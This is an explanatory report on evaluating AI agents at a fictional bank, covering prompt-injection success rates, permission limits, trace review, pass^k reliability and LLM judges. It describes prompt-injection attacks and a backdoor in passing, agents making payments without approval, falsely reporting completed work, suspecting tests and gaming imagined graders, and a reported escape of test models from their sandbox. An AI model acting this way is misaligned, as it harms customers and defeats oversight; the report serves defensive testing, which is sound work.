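The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Suppose all eight successes in Northmere's test came from one case, which worked in eight of its ten runs, while the other 39 cases never worked. The average success rate would still be 2%. An attacker who picked one of the 40 cases at random and repeated it fifty times would have about a 2.5% chance of success, which is roughly his chance of picking the case that works. But an attacker who tried all 40 cases in turn would have at least an 80% chance. Northmere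 should therefore check the rate for each case before it applies the formula to the average.

We can compare the formula with developers' published results. In late 2025, the security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with attacks that it classed as very strong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates for one, ten and 100 attempts. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports figures from the model's system card, which is the developer's published account of its tests. These figures are for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, without additional safeguards. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from a newer benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces them in an extract from Opus 5's system card.

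| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts, most likely because some combinations of attack and task almost never work, however often the tester repeats them. Repeated attempts are still dangerous, and they raised Opus 4.5's rate from under 5% to 63%.

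The number of attempts also matters when no attacker keeps trying. If 10,000 hostile documents reach an agent once each and 0.2% of them work, the bank can expect about 20 successful attacks.

### What tests in 2025 and 2026 found

The newer benchmark covers 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and the operation of screens, with 1,130 attacks, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both of them government bodies. These are the rates at which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts, as of July 2026:

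| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

The gap between the best and worst models is tenfold, so the choice of model clearly matters, but the ranking may not hold for a bank's system. Anthropic helped to develop the test and published the comparison, in which its own models take the first four places. Because the two government bodies were involved, the test is more credible than one that a developer wrote alone, but the published comparison is still not independent.

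Newer models are not always more robust. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor, and the extract on Schneier on Security describes the other versions of GPT-5.6 as less robust. A bank that moves to a cheaper version of the same model should repeat its tests.

The success of a prompt injection attack can depend as much on the entry point as on the model. In VentureBeat's account of Opus 4.6, an attack in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without added safeguards. Attackers targeting an agent that operated a screen succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. A single figure for Opus 4.6 would hide this difference, and neither setting closely resembles a refund agent that calls a few banking tools.

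*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) examines whether comparisons between models hold when the attack enters at a different point. It tests 13 models from six providers on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, including banking, and applies the same scoring rules to two entry points. This design is better for choosing a model than comparing figures from separate system cards. The tests used a temperature of zero, which makes the comparison easier to repeat, but a bank that runs its agent at a higher temperature could see failures in cases that passed at zero.

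Vendors also test safeguards separately from models. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines a classifier that looks for injections with a second component that audits the agent's behaviour. In a comparison of four developers' disclosures, VentureBeat reports that the combination cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. VentureBeat objects that the guardrails were tested on a public benchmark, not on a system that a security team would recognise. The objection is fair, but a tenfold reduction is still useful evidence that such tools stop many known attacks. To judge whether the reduction is worthwhile, a bank would also need to know what share of legitimate tasks the agent completed with the guardrails on.

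The four developers also measure different things, so their headline rates can't be used to rank them quickly. Northmere should ask each vendor for the entry point, the number of attempts, the safeguards in use and the rate of completed tasks. If a vendor can't supply all four, the bank would learn more by running its own cases on both vendors' models.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's best result, in which no attacks succeeded against the company's own browser agent in 129 test scenarios. The headline claims too much, because if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the agent will meet, a true attack success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time. A bank that builds its own agent on the model may also not get the same protection. The same article says OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that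 prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### What a passing result leaves open

A fixed list of attacks becomes easier over time because developers can train models against published cases, and the cases can enter training data by accident. Claude models did so well on Gray Swan's older agent benchmark that it could hardly distinguish between them, which TechFeed gives as the reason it was replaced. The improvement may be real, but a high score on an old test doesn't show a bank how a model will handle new attacks. Northmere should keep some of its own test cases private and regularly add new ones.

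Attackers who adapt to what they observe succeed more often than a fixed set of test attacks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% success rate for such attackers as a meaningful risk.

A pass also covers only the entry points and harms the testers tried. Respan recommends matching each of OWASP's categories to a feature of the system and labelling anything the testers did not reach as untested. A tester who can only chat with Northmere's assistant can test for direct injection but can't inspect how documents enter the store. A model can also contain a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Ordinary tests will miss it unless they happen to include that trigger.

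The list can also be too narrow because the testers think only of theft. If a payment reference made the agent give the customer a fraudster's phone number, no money would leave her account during the conversation. The agent would pass a test that checks only for wrong transfers, though the customer might lose her savings the next day.

Attack success rates don't measure how often a filter blocks honest messages. If a filter stops 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of honest messages, then in a month with 50 attacks and 100,000 honest messages, it stops 45 attacks and blocks about 1,000 honest messages. Some of the people it blocks will need urgent help. For example, it might block a customer who pastes in a suspicious email to ask whether it is a scam, because the email contains hostile text.

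Anthropic found a similar trade-off in coding tests related to cybersecurity, where Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Northmere should therefore test the filter on a large set of real customer messages, including messages about scams and fraud, before turning it on.

### How often attacks occur

Public records contain few incidents of prompt injection. For its 2026 list of the ten main risks, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. Prompt injection would not have made the list if OWASP had ranked risks by number of incidents alone. It stayed first because the votes of security practitioners made up three-quarters of the score and the incidents one-quarter.

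OWASP says fewer successful injections reach a public database because teams work hard to stop them. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, goes further and takes the low count as a sign that defences are working. That may be true, but the incident data can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if few attackers had tried, or if victims hadn't noticed the attacks or hadn't reported them publicly.

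They are even less informative about banks. A ranking of incident types doesn't show how many banks have used exposed agents or how many attacks those agents received. A bank that discovers a few wrongful refunds may also record them as ordinary fraud, especially if nobody examines what the agent had read. A lack of public cases would therefore be weak evidence that a bank is safe. Northmere should keep the text an agent had read before any unexplained action, so that it can recognise an injection later.

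Misinformation shows the opposite pattern in OWASP's data. Practitioners ranked false or unsupported output near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in recorded incidents. For a fee assistant that can't move money, hallucination is probably more frequent than injection. Injection deserves more attention once the system can act, because one successful attack can then do much more damage.

### Limiting the damage

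OWASP holds that a bank should put its effort into limiting what an agent can do rather than into this kind of testing. Its advice, as Invicti quotes it, begins, "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." OWASP says developers should assume that an injection will eventually succeed and build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks.

According to Aikido, a security vendor, OWASP's separate list for agents uses the term "least agency" for the underlying principle, which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The first risk on that list is the hijacking of an agent's goals, which Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes as manipulating an agent's natural-language input to change what the agent is trying to achieve. The industry group FINOS includes the list in its AI governance framework (*OWASP Top 10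 for Agentic Applications*).

Limits are a strong defense because ordinary software can enforce them whatever the model outputs. Northmere could build its refund tool to return only a fee that the customer paid, only to the account that paid it, and only once. A successful injection could then obtain an undeserved refund of perhaps $40, but it could not empty an account. With 20 successes among 10,000 hostile documents, the loss would be about $800. A detector that stopped nine in ten of those successful attacks would leave two, but without the limits either one could cost far more than $800.

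OWASP also cites a design check based on what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent is at risk if it can do all three of these things: access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. HackerDNA explains that removing any one of the three blocks high-impact attacks. Northmere's agent reads private transactions and payment references, so the bank could restrict it to sending information only to the logged-in customer.

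This check works well against data theft but doesn't cover every harm. The false phone number would still reach the customer, because the bank allows the agent to reply to her. To prevent this, the bank could have ordinary software insert phone numbers from an approved list and remove any others.

Microsoft has developed a stricter defence called FIDES, which, according to PYMNTS, uses information flow control to prevent indirect injection in agents deterministically. Information flow control generally means that software labels data by source and blocks certain actions when untrusted data could influence them. It doesn't depend on recognising an attack, but it can also stop useful work. An agent that pays invoices needs account numbers from outside documents, so a strict rule would require a person to approve many payments.

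Limits on what an agent can do protect a bank more than detection does when the worst outcome is a wrong action, but the bank still needs to test whether those limits work. HackerDNA reports that the most common finding in real systems is a tool connected to an account with far more access than the feature needs. A refund tool might be designed to pay only the original account, while the software accepts any account number. An adversarial test that checks the payment record would expose the mistake.

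Tests also help find harms that permissions don't cover, such as misleading replies, and check that a limit hasn't stopped honest customers from getting refunds. Payzun and colleagues recommend adversarial tests for high-risk uses, along with tests of unusual cases. Northmere should keep each successful attack in its private list after the repair, as one of the known failures it retests after every change.

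## Failures in what an agent does

Permission limits cap the damage an agent can do, but it can still make mistakes within them. Northmere's refund agent could return the wrong amount to the right customer, pay the same refund twice or report a refund it never made. A prompt injection can cause such mistakes, but they also happen without an attacker.

An agent's closing message is poor evidence that it did the work. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example from a travel company. A customer asks for a quiet hotel room, and the agent looks up the booking and confirms that it has added the request, but the request field is still empty. Someone who grades only the conversation might well pass the agent, and the customer would discover the mistake at check-in.

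### Kinds of failure

These are the main ways in which an agent's actions can go wrong, with an example of each from Northmere:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong tool | A customer reports a stolen card, and the agent freezes it although the bank's rules say to cancel it |
| Wrong parameter | The agent refunds $40 instead of $15 |
| Exceeded permission | A $150 refund needs a manager's approval, and the agent pays it while the request is pending |
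| Skipped escalation | A customer mentions that she never made the transfer, and the agent refunds the fee without telling the fraud team |
| Repeated or abandoned task | The refund tool responds slowly, so the agent calls it again and pays twice, or it works out the refund and never pays it |
| False report | The refund tool returns an error, and the agent tells the customer that she has her money |

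The best evidence that current models make such mistakes comes from *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), which ran four models 1,600 times on 50 tasks in two simulated banks. The models were Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

In one task, the agent had to pay two suppliers instalments of $6,720 and $4,760. In five of eight attempts, Claude instead paid the full remaining balances of $19,200 and $13,600. These amounts were wrong parameters and also exceeded what the bank had authorised, so a single mistake can belong in more than one row of the table.

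Rupawalla audited nine tasks in which payments required approval through a review queue. Of the 255 attempts that made a payment, 41 (16%) had no matching approval. This count is strict and includes five payments that were $20.47 below the approved amount. In one attempt, Gemini read that its revised request was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, when the bank had authorised only $43,650. Grok never made a payment without a matching approval.

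In another task, a customer had sold a truck and wanted to keep some of the money for payroll but hadn't said how much, so the agent should have asked. In one attempt, Grok noted that nobody had given an amount, put the remaining $10,105.91 into the operating account and offered to change it later. It also told the customer that the bank had released its claim on the truck's title, although it had only asked another department to do so.

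Another mistake with money was charging fees twice. The agent had to credit a customer for two returns and collect a fee on each. In 27 of 32 attempts, it subtracted the fees from the credits and then charged the fees again. All four models did this, and in 23 of the attempts the customer ended up $344.20 short.

Agents also often reached the right decision but left the work unfinished. In single-request tasks, Rupawalla's graders accepted the main decision in 574 of 800 attempts, but in 173 of those (30%) the agent hadn't completed the required actions. A bank that graded only the decision would have counted those 173 attempts as successes.

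Microsoft sorted failed runs by their main cause and averaged the shares over 12 models and five kinds of business. In 77.5% of the failures, a tool returned an error or a lookup found nothing, and the agent didn't recover. The agent changed the wrong record or entered a wrong value in 12.1%, gave a poor final response in 7.9% and never attempted the change in 2.5%. Northmere's testers should include cases where a tool fails, because a test where every tool works would miss the most common problem.

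### One refund at four levels of evidence

Payzun and colleagues distinguish four levels of evidence about an agent according to how much of its work the reviewer can see. For example, if an agent issues a correct refund but takes a forbidden step to do it, a reviewer who sees only the refund will miss the violation.

Suppose a customer complains about a $40 fee on an online transfer. Her account number ends in 4471, but she types 4417, which belongs to somebody else:

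| Step | Tool | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transaction lookup | Account 4417, last 30 days | 23 transactions, none to Germany |
| 2 | Account list | Logged-in customer | Account 4471 |
| 3 | Transaction lookup | Account 4471, last 30 days | $40 fee on an online transfer to Germany |
| 4 | Document search | "international transfer fee online" | Fee schedule: $25 online, $40 in branch |
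| 5 | Refund | Account 4471, $15 | Refund completed |
| 6 | Message | Explanation of the $15 refund | Message delivered |

The refund is correct, but at step 1 the agent read a stranger's transactions. What a reviewer can find out depends on the evidence:

| Level | What the reviewer has | What it reveals here |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | The complaint and the closing message | The amount is right, and nothing looks wrong |
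| Partial logs | Also the retrieved passages and a summary of the tools called | The agent used the current fee schedule, but looked up transactions twice |
| Full trace | Every call with its parameters and result | Account 4417 doesn't belong to this customer |
| Replay | New runs of the same case with one part changed | Why the agent opened the account |

Two lookups in a partial log only suggest a failure, because the agent may have had a good reason for both, such as a customer with two accounts. A reviewer who has the full trace and knows which accounts the customer owns can tell whether the lookups were justified. Software can compare the trace with the customer's accounts on every run.

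In a hypothetical replay, Northmere's testers run the case 50 times unchanged, and the agent opens the stranger's account 41 times. With a different model it does so 38 times, so changing the model hardly helps. When the testers correct the typing error, the agent never opens the stranger's account. Customers will go on mistyping numbers, so the testers restrict the lookup tool to accounts that the logged-in customer owns. The agent can no longer open account 4417, and it still completes the refund in 49 of 50 runs.

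Detecting the other failures also takes different levels of evidence. A $40 refund might show up in the closing message. A list of tool calls is enough to reveal a second refund or a missing call to the fraud team. To catch a false report, the reviewer needs the result that the tool returned, because the message itself may be wrong. Detecting a payment made without approval requires the full trace with timestamps, because the approval may have arrived a minute after the payment.

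If Northmere's agent handled 2,000 complaints a day and each full trace took three minutes to read, reading them all would take 100 hours a day. Partial logs take less storage and are quicker to review, and they may be all that a vendor will supply. It makes sense to have software check account numbers, amounts and approvals in every trace, and to leave questions that need interpretation to people or an LLM judge.

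### Comparing the final records

Testers can avoid reading most traces in a simulated bank by checking what the agent left behind. Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, popularised this method with τ-bench, a family of benchmarks it launched in June 2024. A test runs as follows:

1. The software loads a database with known customers, accounts and transactions.
2. An LLM plays the customer. It has a goal and some private facts, which it reveals as the conversation goes on.
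3. The agent talks to the customer and calls tools that read or change the database.
4. At the end, the software compares the database with the required final state.

For the refund complaint, the required state would contain one new payment of $15 to account 4471 and no other change to any balance. A refund of $40, a second refund, a missing refund and a payment to a stranger would all fail. The agent would also fail if it falsely reported making the refund, because its message doesn't alter the payment records.

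The right final state isn't always what the customer asked for. In an example from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card. The card's rules and the transaction history require the agent to cancel it instead, so an agent that freezes the card fails the test.

This method accepts any route to the right result. Microsoft argues that a test shouldn't prescribe a sequence of tool calls, because an agent might reasonably check a support ticket first or retry a lookup after an error. *FinMCP-Bench* (2026) instead grades financial agents on the tools they call, on the grounds that open-ended financial questions have no standard answer. Its metrics include tool recall, the share of the required tools that the agent used, and tool precision, the share of the tools it used that were required.

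These measures would miss the fault in the refund trace. Suppose the reference solution uses the transaction lookup, the document search, the refund tool and the message tool. The agent used all four, so its recall is 100%. It also used the account list, so its precision is 4/5, or 80%. The measures count each tool once and ignore its parameters, so the lookup on the stranger's account doesn't affect the score. The agent loses points only for checking which account the customer owned, even though that step corrected its mistake.

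Comparing databases would also miss the fault, because reading a record doesn't change it. The final state also doesn't show whether the agent gave the customer a required warning. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the result and the process separately. One of its examples concerns Regulation E, the American rule on errors in electronic transfers. If a customer reports an error orally and the bank requires written confirmation, the bank must tell the customer so and give the address for sending it. An agent that skipped this notice could still file the same dispute as one that gave it.

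Yu and colleagues ran seven models on 120 tasks in six regulated fields. In banking, 94.3% of runs reached the right final state, but only 5.7% also passed every check on the process. Across all six fields, the figures were 69.3% and 13.8%.

The gap is so large partly because a run fails the process checks if it misses a single requirement, however minor. An LLM judged many of the requirements, and its verdict alone failed 329 of the 466 runs that had a right result but a faulty process. The LLM does not seem to have been too harsh. An expert who reviewed 120 runs agreed with 83 of the 87 fails but only 23 of the 33 passes. However, Yu and colleagues had used those runs to develop the judge, and the expert was a software engineer, so the review is weak evidence that the verdicts are right on legal matters. They do not claim that a failed run would break the law.

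Northmere could combine the approaches by comparing the final records with the required state, then checking the trace for a short list of steps that are always forbidden or always required. The agent could otherwise complete the task in any way, but reading other customers' accounts would count as a failure.

### Success over repeated runs

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its runs are independent, it completes eight in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). To complete eight in a row 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of 98.7% on each run.

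Sierra's benchmarks report this as pass^k, the chance that an agent solves a task in all of k independent runs. Testers who run a task n times and see c successes estimate it as

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. They then take the average over all tasks. With six successes in eight runs and k = 2, the estimate is 15/28, or about 54%.

Pass^k can distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on each of ten tasks, while another always solves nine of them and never solves the tenth. Both succeed in 90% of runs, but pass^8 is 43% for the first and 90% for the second. Northmere could use the second agent for the nine tasks it always solves and give the tenth to staff, but it would have to check all of the first agent's work.

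Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks. GPT-5.4 did best, succeeding in 65.4% of runs, but its reliability varied by task. It passed 128 tasks in all 20 runs, failed 45 in all 20, and had mixed results on the other 334. If its chance of success had been 65.4% on every task, it would almost never have passed one 20 times in a row.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 succeeded in nearly the same share of runs, 37.9% and 37.7%, but Claude passed every run on 13.8% of the tasks and Kimi on only 3.2%. Kimi solved more tasks at least once.

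Pass@k, which is easily confused with pass^k, is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k runs. It suits work such as programming, where someone can test each attempt and keep one that passes. A bank can't use a refund agent this way, because a failed attempt may already have sent money out. For GPT-5.4 on these tasks, pass@20 is 91.1% and pass^20 is 25.3%, so Northmere should ask vendors which measure they are quoting.

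The plain success rate, not pass^8, measures the share of customers who receive good service. At a 90% success rate, 1,000 of every 10,000 complaints go wrong, whether or not the failures fall on the same tasks. A bank needs the plain success rate to estimate its losses and pass^k to find out which tasks it can safely hand over to an agent.

### Results on banking tasks

Early agents did poorly even on simple retail and airline tasks. Sierra reported that agents based on GPT-4 solved fewer than half of the tasks, and solved only about 25% of them in every one of eight runs. Leading models now succeed in more than 80% of single runs on these older tasks.

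The banking tasks, part of the release described in Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, are newer and harder. In the 97 tasks, customers ask a fictional financial company to replace cards, dispute transactions or close accounts. *Learning on the Job* (2026) explains that the agent receives no business rules at the start and has to find them in about 700 documents. Some of its tools also appear only in those documents. A task takes 9.5 tool calls on average and as many as 33.

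| Source | Best model | Success on one run | Success on all of four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Sierra's later update | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Artificial Analysis | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | Not given |

The 9.3% figure comes from Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*. The most recent scores come from the *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. Grok 4.6 scored 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 50.5%, so the top three are nearly level. The rows of the table are only roughly comparable because the agents didn't all search the documents in the same way. Even so, the best score has about doubled since March, though the best models still fail nearly half the time.

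Agents often fail even when they have the right documents. When Shi and colleagues put the necessary documents straight into the prompt, the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded in only 39.7% of runs. Sierra reports that many models carry out the expected actions and then add others that the customer didn't permit, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as ordering a replacement card. Failing such runs is reasonable, because a bank wouldn't want an agent to file disputes that nobody requested.

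Rupawalla's simulated banks tested newer models, with eight attempts at each of 25 single-request tasks and 25 tasks that involved a conversation with a bank employee. These are the shares of attempts that met every requirement, and the shares of tasks that the model passed all eight times:

| Model | Single request: attempts passed | Single request: all eight | Conversation: attempts passed | Conversation: all eight |
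|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 32% | 42.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 24% | 44.0% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0% | 36.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 4% | 36.5% | 0% |

With 25 tasks of each type, most of the differences between models could be due to chance. The 95% interval for Sol's 55% runs from about 40% to 70%, and only its lead over Grok in that column remained statistically significant after Rupawalla corrected for the number of comparisons. The gap between passing once and passing every time is much clearer. Grok solved 22 of the 25 conversation tasks at least once, but it solved none in all eight attempts.

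Full passes are a demanding standard. In the supplier task, 31 of 32 attempts replaced a review note and dropped its statement that supporting documents were already attached. Some banks would consider that a minor fault and others a serious gap in their records. But any bank would count the double charges and unapproved payments as faults, and these support Rupawalla's conclusion that banks shouldn't yet let agents run financial workflows unsupervised.

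A correct total can also hide errors in who gets the money. In one task, the agent had to divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners. Every attempt paid out exactly $40,000, so a check on the total would have passed them all. But Gemini in all eight attempts and Grok in seven omitted an unpaid $275 debt from the calculation, which gave one partner $165 too much and the other two $96.25 and $68.75 too little.

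Microsoft's tasks include an online bank, where GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.3% of runs. Newer models did worse in Rupawalla's banks, so the choice of tasks evidently affects the score more than a newer generation of models does. Northmere could not use any of these figures to predict how often its own refund agent will fail.

### How far simulated tests carry over

A simulated customer can be easier to satisfy than a real one. In Rupawalla's truck sale, an LLM played the employee who passed on the customer's wishes. The agent put all the money in the operating account without asking. The simulated employee had been instructed not to treat an existing payment as proof of what the customer wanted, but after seeing the result, it told the agent to leave the money there. A real customer who needed that money to pay down a loan would probably have complained.

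The answer keys can be wrong as well. According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a Princeton leaderboard, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, such as incorrect answers or rules that contradict each other. Sierra has since added corrections to the older tasks. The banking tasks were prepared more carefully, since two people who hadn't written them reviewed each one. A bank that builds its own tests should still expect to find mistakes in them.

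Some agents detect signs that they are being tested. In Rupawalla's development runs, one agent described an email as "likely planted" and raised the possibility that the task was a trap. Rupawalla revised the conspicuous cues and removed the instruction that had prompted the suspicion. An agent that behaves more carefully when it detects signs of a test would look safer than it is, though agents speculated about the evaluator in both successful and unsuccessful runs.

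He also used models he was testing to help write the tasks, play the employee and grade the results. A second grader agreed with the first on about 98% of the verdicts on whole attempts, but both graders could share the same error. The environments are private, which keeps the tasks out of training data but makes them hard for outsiders to check.

A real payment system can also be down for an hour, accept a request but not return the result until the next day, or change its format without notice. Northmere could run the agent on live complaints with the refund tool switched off, and compare the refunds it would have made with those that staff made. This would test the agent on real customers' first messages, but not on their replies to it.

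### What an agent's stated reasons are worth

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. This text is often part of the trace and can be useful to reviewers. In one of Rupawalla's development runs, Gemini had to credit a customer with $204. It reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions" and posted $121 and $83 separately. The customer lost nothing, but a reviewer who saw only the payments could not have known that the agent was following a grading rule it had imagined.

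However, an LLM's explanation of an action is not a reliable record of what caused it. An agent might open the wrong account because of a line in a stranger's letter, but explain that it was verifying the customer's details. Rupawalla cautions that his examples don't establish the internal causes of the models' behaviour.

*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) describes a small test of whether unsupported statements in an agent's reasoning could warn a bank of bad actions. The test used TradeArena, a simulated trading system. Over 52 weekly decisions, an LLM explained what it wanted to hold in an American share index, Bitcoin and Ethereum. A separate risk layer could reduce or block the positions, and a simulated market could reject the orders.

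Software flagged explanations that cited news that wasn't in the prompt, contradicted the latest price movement, expressed high confidence on weak price evidence or denied earlier trouble. Xue then correlated the flags with interventions by the risk layer and with rejected orders.

This design can give only weak evidence of a link. With 52 decisions, a correlation below about 0.27 can't be distinguished from chance, even if one treats each week as independent. An explanation can deny earlier trouble only after trouble has occurred, so the flag for such denials is partly tied to failures by definition. Rejected orders also depend on the software around the agent. In a separate test with a trading rule that used no LLM, removing the risk layer raised the average number of rejected orders from 22 to 62. The flags also stand in mechanically for human judgement. Xue provides a form for human labelling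 but no completed labels.

Another of his experiments points to a more basic limit, which is that each of an agent's reasons could be well supported while its decisions together take too much risk. LLMs divided money among 51 shares and gave a reason for each company, but some of the shares tended to rise and fall together, and the risk layer had to cut the positions. Northmere would do better to check the orders or refunds directly and use the stated reasons as a clue when something has gone wrong.

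### What American banks changed after July 2026

During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI models with fewer safeguards than the company's public products escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and elsewhere. Hindustan Times reported, based on unnamed sources in banks and industry, that several large and mid-sized American banks then tightened the controls on their own agents.

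Four sources said banks limit what internal agents can reach, for example by separating them from critical systems. Two said banks were restricting agents' credentials and keeping test environments apart from daily operations. The banks are also reviewing "kill switches", which disconnect a faulty agent from other systems and identify any processes it has started. One source said the banks limit how long an agent can keep working.

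They also keep passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach. Protecting the records matters for every kind of trace review, because an agent that can edit its own trace could remove the lookup of account 4417. The software that runs the tools should write the trace, and the agent should have no permission to change it.

The report gives no figures on how many banks have made each change or whether the changes work, and some of the controls existed before July. The sources said no bank had suffered such an incident. The measures are still sensible, but they mainly address agents that exceed their permissions or run too long. They would do little about a refund of $40 instead of $15, because the agent is allowed to use the refund tool on that account.

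Shutting down an agent interrupts its work, and one source said that banks were testing backup processes for tasks such as loan processing and fraud detection. If Northmere disconnected its refund agent between steps 5 and 6, the customer would have her $15 but no message. Whoever took over would need the trace to see that the refund had gone through. Without it, they might pay the refund again.

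## Using a language model as the judge

Fixed rules can catch a refund sent to the wrong account, but they can't detect when an explanation of a savings rate omits a condition. An LLM judge can check every answer for such omissions, but the bank needs to know how reliable the judge's verdicts are.

### How a judge works

A judge is an ordinary LLM with a prompt written for grading. Grading one answer from the fee assistant would take four steps:

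1. Software assembles a prompt from the criteria, the customer's question, the passages that the search returned and the assistant's answer.
2. The prompt asks for a short reason, followed by a verdict in a fixed format, such as "pass" or "fail" for each criterion.
3. The LLM generates the reason and the verdict.
4. Software reads the verdict and stores it with the reason and the version of the judge.

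The material in the prompt largely determines which errors the judge can catch. *FinLFQA* (2025), a test of long answers about company reports, gives its judge the reports, the question, the answer to be scored and a correct answer. The judge scores accuracy, numerical correctness and support from the reports, each from 1 to 5, and software adds the three scores. An answer with one badly wrong figure could get 1 for numerical correctness and 5 for each of the others, the same total as an answer that is slightly weak on everything, so a bank would do better to keep the scores separate.

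A judge can also choose between two answers. This works well for comparing two versions of an assistant, because picking the better answer is often easier than scoring one. But comparing every pair among ten versions takes 45 comparisons, and the judge can pick a winner even when both answers give a wrong fee. Northmere's live assistant produces only one answer to each question, so the bank needs a judge that grades single answers.

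The judge's stated reason helps a reviewer find the disputed sentence quickly, but it is no more reliable than the reasons an agent gives for its actions. Payzun and colleagues advise treating it as evidence rather than truth.

### A rubric for the fee assistant

A rubric is the written list of criteria. For the fee assistant, it could look like this:

| Criterion | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts | Every fee, rate and date matches the current price list | Any of them is wrong, out of date or belongs to another product |
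| Conditions | The answer states every condition that could change what this customer pays or earns | It omits one, such as the $5,000 minimum for the 4% savings rate |
| Support | The passages support every other claim | A passage contradicts a claim, or no passage supports it |
| Relevance | The answer addresses the customer's question | It answers a different question |
| Refusal | The assistant declines only if the passages lack the answer | It declines although a passage has the answer, or guesses when none does |
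| Urgent cases | The answer directs a report of theft or fraud to the right team | It deals only with the fee |

The answer passes only if it passes every row of the rubric that applies. "You will earn 4% on your savings" passes on amounts but fails on conditions. A judge told only to decide whether the answer is "accurate and helpful" might well pass it. The rubric leaves out tone because politeness shouldn't make up for a wrong fee.

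Some published rubrics use scales and set a minimum for each criterion. In *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, Ahuja (2026) scores drafts for investment bankers from 0 to 5 on seven criteria. For high-stakes work, he recommends an average of at least 4 and no score below 3.

A good rubric can bring a judge's scores much closer to experts' grades. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.20 without a rubric and 0.63 with one. Somebody without financial expertise wrote the prompt for scoring without the rubric, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap. Human graders using the rubric reached a correlation of 0.97 with the lead expert, well above the judge's 0.63.

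### Reference answers and tools

The best-known study of LLM judges, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), tested whether including a correct answer in the prompt helps the judge. GPT-4 graded pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, once in each order, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. That number fell to six when GPT-4 was instructed to solve the problem first, and to three when the prompt included a reference answer.

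GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems on its own, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers, before it saw the answers it was judging. This method works for mathematics but not for Northmere's overdraft fee, which no LLM can work out from first principles.

A judge that has a reliable reference answer only has to check whether another answer agrees with it. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, a judge with reference answers matched human labels in 93% of 300 cases. Northmere can use a judge this way on its reference set.

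For live questions, a bank can give the judge evidence instead. *FinTradeBench* (2026) checks answers about shares against the evidence available at the time, partly because plausible language can hide a wrong quantity. For Northmere, the evidence should come from the system that charges the fees, because the passages the assistant saw may be out of date.

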